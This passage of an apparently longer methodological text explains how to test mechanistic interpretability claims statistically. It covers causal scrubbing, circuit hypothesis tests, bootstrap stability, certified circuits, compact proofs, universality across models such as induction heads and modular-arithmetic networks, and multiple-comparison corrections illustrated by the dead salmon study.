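2. The algorithm picks an input from the dataset and starts at the model's output.
3. For each component that feeds the output in the diagram, it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on the information that the component supposedly carries.
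4. It computes the component's value on this new input, and repeats step 3 for the components that feed it, with the new input as the one to match.
5. For everything that the diagram treats as irrelevant, it uses values from random inputs.
6. It compares the average performance of this scrubbed model with that of the original model and of a fully randomised one.

One way to report the result is as the share of performance that survives:

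$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{F_{\text{scrubbed}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose that, according to the explanation, the name movers carry only the unrepeated name, and the S-inhibition heads that feed them carry only whether the repeated name came first or second. For the Mary and John sentence, the algorithm might take the name movers' values from a sentence where Anna and Mary go to the park and Anna gives away a ball, because "Mary" is the unrepeated name there too. The S-inhibition heads that feed those name movers would get their values from a third sentence in which the repeated name also comes first, say one about Tom and Lucy in which Tom gives away a book.

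If "Mary" then beats "John" by as much as usual, the explanation passes on this sentence. But Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads also transmit the repeated name itself. In this example, they would steer the name movers away from "Tom" instead of "Anna". The preference for "Mary" should weaken, and the lower score would show that the explanation left something out.

Causal scrubbing can't catch every false explanation. The score is an average, so errors may cancel. If every repeated name in the dataset is repeated in the same position, the algorithm can't distinguish a head that uses the repetition from one that uses the position. An explanation can also pass by being uninformative. If an explanation has each component carrying the entire input, the only replacement the algorithm can use is the original input, so nothing changes and the score is perfect.

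### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness gap of 13% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore turns three ideals into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, a claim the researcher assumes is true unless the data would be very unlikely under it. Here the null hypotheses describe an ideal circuit, so rejecting one is evidence against the circuit being tested.

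| Test | Null hypothesis | Mary and John circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. | Fails: it does so on 24%. |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores. | Fails (p = 0.01). |
| Minimality | Removing any connection changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant connection would, at least 90% of the time. | Fails: some connections are unnecessary. |

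For the independence test, Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the two sets of scores were related, then shuffled one set many times to see how often chance produced as strong a relation. For minimality, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its new connections, to get a sample of connections that presumably do nothing. They used 10,000 such connections for the Mary and John circuit, and adjusted for the number of connections they tested.

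Two artificial circuits passed all three tests. They came from programs compiled into transformers, so the right answers were known. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed the equivalence test, though one of them, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, passed the other two tests.

Passing is weak evidence when the sample is small, because there may be too little data to reject a flawed circuit. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a flawed circuit. The equivalence test also ignores how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. It would reject a circuit that always scored slightly below the model, but pass one that scored far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the other half.

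The two more flexible tests from Shi and colleagues compare a circuit with random ones. The Mary and John circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But when they replaced the missing values with values from sentences with other names, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, which suggests that damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's importance. They could also delete about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. The circuit is far better than chance, but it is incomplete and larger than it needs to be.

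### What 500 prompts can show

Suppose a researcher decides in advance what it means for an explanation to hold on a prompt, tests it on 500 new prompts, and finds that it holds on all of them. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

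$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 prompts, the bound is about 0.6%. If the explanation had held on 450 of the 500, the estimated success rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 93%.

These figures apply only to the distribution that the prompts came from, and testing more prompts from it would not reveal failures on other kinds of prompts. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the repeated name 0.7% of the time. They then used their explanation to design harder sentences that mention Mary a second time, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before John gives anything away. With both names occurring twice, the model preferred the wrong one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. On the harder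 sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

The prompts also have to be independent. If 500 prompts come from five templates, with 100 sets of names and places in each, the results within a template may be nearly identical. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. With $m$ prompts per template, the effective number of observations is

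$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation within a template | Effective observations | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 46 | 6% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

When every prompt succeeds, the results don't vary, so the researcher can't use them to estimate $\rho$ and needs another source, such as earlier experiments. The finding that templates can produce different circuits is a reason to expect a high $\rho$.

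The unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these five templates, new names and places test it well, and the 500 prompts may count as 500 observations. If it covers any English sentence in which someone gives something to one of two people, each template is closer to a single observation. Even a perfect result on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates would then leave an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate. A researcher with time for 500 prompts would learn more about the broader claim from 100 templates with five prompts each.

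### Whether another sample would produce the same circuit

The calculations so far test a fixed explanation. But researchers also use a sample of prompts to find a circuit, and another sample might have led them to a different one. They can use bootstrap resampling to estimate how much the circuit depends on the sample. If they have 500 prompts, they draw 500 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. They rerun the entire search on the new set, repeat this perhaps 100 times, and compare the circuits. If the prompts come from a few templates, they should draw all the prompts from a template together, because drawing single prompts would make the circuit look more stable than it is.

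The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections (or components) in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 26 heads that share 20 of them have 32 distinct heads in total, so the index is 20/32, or about 0.63. They would have to share 24 heads to reach 0.8.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used this approach on GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary and John task, choosing between singular and plural verbs, and completing a date range with a later year. They first measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast approximations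 that researchers generally use in larger searches, it often exceeded the mean.

This variation is between prompts, so it matters only when a researcher generalises from one prompt to others. Averaging over prompts reduces the error. With 500 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of about 2% of the mean. The circuit may still be unstable, because a search typically keeps connections above a cut-off, and tiny changes can add or remove those near it.

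Méloux and colleagues then compared circuits from different sets of prompts. In the table, circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the model's.

| Source of variation | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. Another possible reason is that a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase prompts for the verb task. Changing the search settings could alter the circuits even more.

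They propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They describe this threshold as tentative, and the index counts every connection equally, however much it contributes to the behaviour. They also caution that some instability may come from small samples or poor approximations, so it does not prove that several explanations fit equally well.

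### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to give a guarantee about which components belong to a circuit. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, searches for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, such as 95%, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out.

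Anani and colleagues prove that certified decisions survive any $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. The reasoning is fairly simple. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, a run happens to delete every example that someone might have changed, and the change then makes no difference to it. So $r$ changes can lower a component's inclusion rate by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. Requiring the rate to stay above one half gives

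$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With their default settings for images, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the guarantee covers a single change. Their largest guarantee covers 59 changes, which at the same threshold would mean deleting about 99% of the examples in each run. According to the theorem, the decision stays the same, but this formula seems to ensure only that most runs would still match it. A component certified at 95% couldn't switch to the opposite decision, though its agreement across runs might fall below 95%.

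On the Mary and John task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small matched the ordinary circuit's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections. On prompts from a shifted distribution, it had 40% fewer connections than the ordinary circuit and was slightly more accurate. Reusing intermediate results kept the total running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

The guarantee covers stability under small changes to the dataset. If a search makes the same mistake on nearly every subset, the method will certify the mistake. A guarantee against 59 changes also doesn't cover replacing 100 prompts from one template with prompts from another, so a stable circuit still needs tests on new templates.

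### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits with little overlap may still do the same thing, so an unstable circuit does not necessarily undermine the explanation built on it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model reads a series of unrelated words, then some distracting words, then the start of the series again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control that drew from all four. They extracted 75 circuits, using three independent samples for each condition in each of five Pythia models.

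The circuits looked specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, but the average Jaccard index for same-band circuits was only 0.39 in the largest model and below 0.8 in all five. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger.

The researchers then checked whether these differences had any function. They took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that occurred only in the circuits for one band. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with words from that band, but on average the added ones improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping activations between inputs from different bands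 also worked almost as well as swapping within a band.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would detect a real one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of them, they confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and their method detected the difference in all six. It could still have missed very small effects in the copying task, as well as specialisation in the features inside a component or at particular positions in the text.

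In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

A low Jaccard index is therefore good evidence against a claim that names particular connections, but weak evidence against a claim about what the circuit does. GPT-2 small could still copy the unrepeated name even if the circuit changed enough to refute a claim about which connections do the copying. To show that two circuits are different mechanisms, a researcher has to run each on the other's inputs. In the copying task, the circuits mostly worked on each other's inputs. The differences between templates in the Mary and John task may be real, but Bayat Makou and colleagues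 note that the study that found them did not include this test.

### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can avoid the sampling problem. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all, which takes a lot of computation but no understanding of the model. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the model works, so a short proof that gives a good guarantee of accuracy is evidence for the explanation it relies on.

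In these models, the head gives exponentially more weight to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues could therefore check a much smaller set of sequences, each with at most three different numbers, and use the results to bound the errors on all the rest. For anything the explanation left out, they assumed the worst possible value, whereas ordinary ablation uses a typical one.

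| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes even less compute, but its guarantee is much weaker. The models' real accuracy is the same in all three rows, so the lost points reflect gaps in the explanation or in the way the proof uses it. Gross and colleagues found signs that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees for proofs of similar length.

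A guarantee of 95.3% holds for the true average over all inputs, with no sampling error, but it does not identify the inputs on which the model might fail. For a claim about the output on one input, running the model on that input takes less compute and is more informative.

The main obstacle to larger models is that worst-case errors compound. *Interactions between Crosscoder Features*, a paper from 2026, shows how this happens. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features, to outline a proof that nobody would have to write by hand. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest possible error after the next is

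$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the new error from describing that layer with features. If every layer could double an error, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. Real errors may partly cancel, but the proof has to allow for the worst case.

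The researchers tried the method on a language model that writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters, just over a quarter as many as GPT-2 small. They obtained useful guarantees for single MLP layers, but the guarantee for the whole model was too weak to rule anything out.

Hadad and colleagues prove the more limited claim that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's for all small changes to an image. They do this with a verifier, a program that can establish a property for every point in a continuous region. In their experiments, circuits found by sampling could stop being faithful to the model after even tiny changes. Their results so far are for small image classifiers, and the method would need adapting for language, where changing one word is a discrete step and many of the points between two words correspond to no text.

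## Test a claim about a whole class of models

A claim about a class of models covers networks that nobody has examined, so each trained model counts as one observation. Running 10,000 prompts through GPT-2 small measures that model precisely but still gives only one observation about language models.

Suppose a researcher trains five models independently and finds the same mechanism in all five. If a share $\pi$ of the class has the mechanism, the probability of this result is $\pi^5$. As with prompts, setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% bound. For $n$ models,

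$$\pi^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Finding the mechanism in five out of five models gives a lower bound of about 55% on the share of the class that has it, so it could be missing from almost half the class. Finding it in 34 out of 34 raises the bound to about 92%. Showing that at least 90% of the class has the mechanism takes 29 models with no failures.

The formula assumes that the models are independent draws from the class. If the class is "networks trained with this recipe", the models can share data, code and design, because these are part of the recipe, and only the random choices in training need to differ. If the class is "transformers", this sharing is a problem, because a quirk of one dataset or one company's code could put the mechanism into every model in the sample. The correction for prompts from the same template also applies to models from the same family.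 If 34 models came from four families of similar size, and the correlation within a family were 0.5, they would count as about seven independent models, and the lower bound would drop from 92% to about 66%.

### One set of weights and the procedure behind it

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a trained model from the procedure that produced it. Most published results on BERT came from a few released sets of weights, so it was unclear which findings would hold if BERT were retrained. They trained BERT 25 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

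In one test, on gender bias, they used each BERT model to train systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. They measured how closely each system's bias across occupations correlated with the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy was about 63% whatever the seed, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Depending on the seed, someone testing a single model could have concluded that BERT picks up these stereotypes strongly or barely at all.

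They also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which applies bootstrap resampling to models and test examples together. They used it to compare two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns, one that gave existing models some extra training and one that started from scratch. Starting from scratch gave a lower average correlation (0.19 against 0.26). How convincing that difference looks depends on what the bootstrap redraws:

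| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Redrawing only the seeds limits the conclusion to these 60 occupations, and redrawing only the occupations limits it to these particular models. A claim about the training procedure and occupations in general requires redrawing both, and the evidence for that claim is weak.

The same reasoning applies to the average effect of ablating a component. Let $\sigma_M$ be the standard deviation of the effect between models and $\sigma_P$ between prompts. If every model sees the same prompts, and no prompt matters more to one model than to another, the variance of the overall average is

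$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{n_M} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P}$$

Suppose $\sigma_M$ is 10 percentage points and $\sigma_P$ is 30. With one model and 500 prompts, the standard error is 10.1 points. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 lowers it only to 10.0, while testing 25 models on the original 500 prompts lowers it to 2.4. A researcher with one model also cannot estimate $\sigma_M$, so the published error bar would probably reflect only the variation among prompts.

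Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of resource to models that generate text in *PolyPythias*, which covers ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but agreement between runs on individual multiple-choice questions was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An explanation of why one model gave a particular answer may therefore not apply to another model of the same size, because the other model may have answered differently.

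Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in error during training. A researcher who picked five of those ten at random would miss both outliers 22% of the time. Computing costs limited the collection to models with at most 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture ten times, but those models are not public. Outsiders can rarely study even a second run of the largest commercial models.

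### Induction heads in 34 models

The best-known class-level claim about language models concerns induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random text, attends to whatever followed the current word piece last time and makes the model more likely to predict it again.

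They made two claims. The modest one is that these heads contribute to in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts later parts of a text better than earlier parts. The ambitious one is that the heads account for most of it in large models. Early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion word pieces, in-context learning improved abruptly, and induction heads formed in the same window. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

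| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| The heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Entering this study in the formula as 34 successes out of 34 would be wrong. The sample includes ordinary one-layer models, which never form induction heads. The researchers trained each model once, so they could not separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of its random seed. All models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, which makes the results less independent.

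An induction head normally relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, so the model needs at least two layers, which would explain the one-layer failures. Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that a single layer could see the preceding word piece. In-context learning then jumped in one-layer models, and it jumped sooner than usual in two-layer models. This experiment supports limiting the claim to "transformers with more than one layer" better than a few more successes would, because it tests the reason for the limit.

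The claim that many models have induction heads has held up better than the claim about how much those heads contribute to in-context learning. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, in which induction heads, name movers and other specialised heads all appeared in Pythia models after 2 to 10 billion word pieces of training, whatever the model's size. According to Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), researchers still dispute how directly induction heads drive in-context learning.

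### Rival accounts of modular arithmetic

Researchers have disagreed for years about what small networks trained on arithmetic do, even though these networks should be an easier case because researchers can train dozens of them and inspect every weight.

The sequence began when Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock face with 113 hours. The network places each number on several circles, as if on clocks running at different speeds, and adds the angles. For a circle with frequency $w$, the score of a candidate answer $c$ to $a + b$ is proportional to

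$$\cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. The main network used five frequencies. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues examined one network in full and reported broadly consistent results for others with different depths, amounts of training data and moduli.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the account to other operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. A matrix can represent each rearrangement, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks learn such matrices and multiply them, and that adding angles is a special case. They tested 56 networks, covering seven operations and two architectures with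 four seeds for each combination.

All 56 networks seemed to use this method, but with different sets of matrices. In 50 more runs on rearrangements of five objects, both the choice of matrices and the number of sets varied with the seed. Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for "weak universality" (networks share general principles) and against "strong universality" (networks share the same features and circuits).

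*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then reported a second method for modular addition. It named this method the Pizza and the method of adding angles the Clock. In the Pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums differ.

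This weakness provides a test. For a Pizza network, the score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a - b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w(a + b - c)\big)$$

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one such network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who tested only that formula might have counted this network as a confirmation.

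Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of the attention mechanism. Pizza networks dominated when attention was weak and Clock networks when it was strong, and the change from Pizza to Clock required stronger attention in wider networks. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles at all. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. These percentages describe the mixture of designs they chose to train, many with artificially weakened attention. A sample of ordinary transformers could give quite different percentages.

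The next disagreement was over how to describe networks of the same kind. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated Chughtai and colleagues' setup for rearrangements of five and six objects. In their account, nearly every neuron sorts rearrangements into sets, such as those that put object 1 in position 5, and the network combines many of these set memberships to identify the answer, without multiplying matrices.

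In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed another circuit and used compact proofs, the method Gross and colleagues applied to networks that find the largest number. They also pointed out that the two earlier accounts contradict each other. This contradiction helped prompt Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework.

Training more networks would not have prevented this dispute. A result of 56 out of 56 gives a lower bound of about 95% on the share of networks that fit the claim. But if the researchers misread what the neurons do, they may misread all 56 networks in the same way. A larger sample only protects against an unrepresentative choice of networks. To catch a mistaken interpretation, researchers need a test on which the rival accounts make different predictions, as the Clock and the Pizza do.

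Recent work has looked for a description broad enough to cover the variety. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different circuits, much as *On the geometry and topology of representations* finds a shared class of geometric structures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small set of frequencies in recurrent networks too, which process their input one step at a time. Whether modular addition has a universal mechanism therefore depends largely on how much two networks have to share:

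| What the networks must share | Finding |
|---|---|
| A small set of frequencies | Found in transformers and recurrent networks |
| Numbers arranged in circles | 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and fewer of the deeper ones |
| The Clock method | Depends on width and the strength of attention |
| The same frequencies or matrices | Differs between seeds |

### What counts as the same mechanism

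Since a head's number says nothing about its job in another model, Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They sit at a similar depth.
- They form at a similar point in training.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- Their weights or activations have a similar geometric arrangement.

Trott regards the first as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The others add detail, and two models can match on one of them but not another. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous word piece in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. They appeared at almost the same time in all the models, after about 2 billion word pieces of training. The average correlation between two models' development curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. The heads' positions were much less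 consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not establish that they do the same job.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern in heads that help Pythia-14M work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. The ability developed in much the same way across seeds, but the layer containing the key heads varied. The paper suggests that the models may have different mechanisms for the same ability, but a head could also do the same job one layer later. Deciding between these explanations would take interventions in both models.

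Loose criteria for matching heads across models make universality easy to find, even by chance. Suppose an unrelated head has a 5% chance of passing as a match, independently of the others. Searching the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small would then produce at least one false match 46% of the time, and searching all 144 heads would almost guarantee one. But when Bali and colleagues let a head's best match come from any layer, similarity scores rose only slightly, so widening the search made little difference in that case.

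Their high scores in the first and last layers may partly reflect heads that are hard to tell apart. Heads in those layers resembled one another more than heads in the middle did, and a head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another model. The scores also fell sharply with longer prompts. They rose substantially when the researchers used a training method that keeps weights small more effectively, so a claim about "GPT-style models" may need to specify the training method.

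A coarse measure can hide differences too. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of four small models trained from different seeds. But the researchers examined three of the four less closely, and they acknowledge that wanting universality is in tension with wanting to detect real differences. Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2024 that some neurons recur across training runs of GPT-2. This supports a claim about those neurons, but most of the network could still differ from run to run.

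*What, Where, and How* argues against treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. It found that the amount programming languages share internally differed across models of computer code, but the ranking of languages by that amount was the same.

Comparisons are harder still if each model has several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants in three models. In all three, some variants of the Mary and John task produced circuits that failed on each other's sentences. Two models could therefore look different just because a researcher tested them on different variants. Overlap in connections was again a poor guide to whether circuits worked on each other's sentences. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

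A researcher should choose the criterion for a shared mechanism before comparing models, and it should exclude at least one rival mechanism. For example, the criterion "some head attends to the unrepeated name and raises the score of whatever name it attends to" excludes a model that works by suppressing the repeated name. Swapping names in every model would test whether each one meets this criterion.

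### When one counterexample is enough

A single model without the mechanism refutes a claim that every model in the class has it. If the claim is that most models have it, one exception only lowers the estimate, and lowers it much more in a small sample. One exception among 34 models reduces the lower bound from 92% to about 87%, while one among five reduces it from 55% to about 34%. No number of exceptions refutes a claim that models of this kind *can* learn the mechanism.

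The Pizza networks refute the claim that every network trained on modular addition uses the Clock, but not the claim that the Clock is common among transformers with ordinary attention. Similarly, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that induction heads in GPT-2 work differently from the ones they described in their own models, with an earlier head passing on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifting it forward by one. This is a counterexample to the claim that all induction heads work as they described, but not to the claim that transformers with more than one layer form induction heads.

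Before accepting a model as a counterexample, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that the search missed the mechanism. If all 34 models in a sample had the mechanism and the search detected it 90% of the time, there would be a 97% chance of missing it in at least one model. Ablation could easily miss a mechanism if a backup component took over for the ablated one.

The model also has to belong to the class, so people may be tempted to redraw the boundary after each failure. For example, someone might exclude the two outliers in *PolyPythias* because their training was unstable. That would be reasonable if the rule were set before anyone looked for the mechanism. Excluding them because they lacked the mechanism would make the claim impossible to refute.

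A claim about a class of models, and the boundary drawn around that class, are more credible when there is an explanation for why the pattern holds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast a law, such as gases expanding when heated at constant pressure, with an accident, such as every member of a certain school board being bald. A pattern found in 34 models could be either. The one-layer experiment with induction heads is evidence for something closer to a law, because it predicted the effect of a change in architecture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of why training reliably turns random weights into circular features in two-layer networks.

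Such reasons matter more because nobody can draw a random sample of language models. Trott points out that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests and do not represent the range of possible models. The lower bounds of 55% and 92% apply to whatever population the sampled models came from. Extending them to next year's models requires arguing that those models will resemble the sample in the ways that produce the mechanism.

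## Rule out explanations produced by the search itself

Researchers usually examine many components and try several analyses before they settle on an explanation. A wide enough search can produce a convincing result even when there is nothing to find. This can happen with any kind of claim, from the cause of a single output to a mechanism that 34 models seem to share.

### The dead salmon

The standard warning in neuroscience comes from *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides space, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. In 16 voxels the difference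 was significant at p < 0.001, which means that chance alone would produce one so large in fewer than one test in a thousand. Several of these voxels formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

With 8,064 tests, chance should produce about eight such results. Bennett and colleagues found sixteen, but neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to come in clumps. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

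The same correction applies to a search through a neural network. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small respond differently to positive and negative film reviews, and calculates a p-value for each head. If no head does, a threshold of 0.05 will still flag about seven of them. The chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent, is

$$1 - 0.95^{144} \approx 99.9\%$$

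The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false positive to 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged heads. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that passes and flags that head along with every head that has a smaller p-value.

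Suppose nine heads have p-values below 0.05. The table shows the five smallest, and the other four are above 0.01.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00035 | 0.00069 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00035 | 0.00104 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00035 | 0.00139 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.00035 | 0.00174 |

The researcher would report nine heads without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Bonferroni. The number of tests used in the correction has to include those left out of the final paper. If the researcher also tried the 12 MLP blocks and repeated everything on three sets of reviews, there would be 468 tests, and only the first head would pass Bonferroni.

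Corrections can also hide real effects. Murphy notes in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* that some neuroscientists considered corrections too conservative for this reason, and that Bennett suggested reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

### Probing a network with random weights

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues tried something similar with BERT. They gave the model random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on.

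The photographs had no effect on the dead salmon's brain, but the words of a review do affect a random network's activations. The network consistently maps "wonderful" and "terrible" to different activations, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result, because sentiment really is decodable from the random network. A successful probe therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to represent sentiment.

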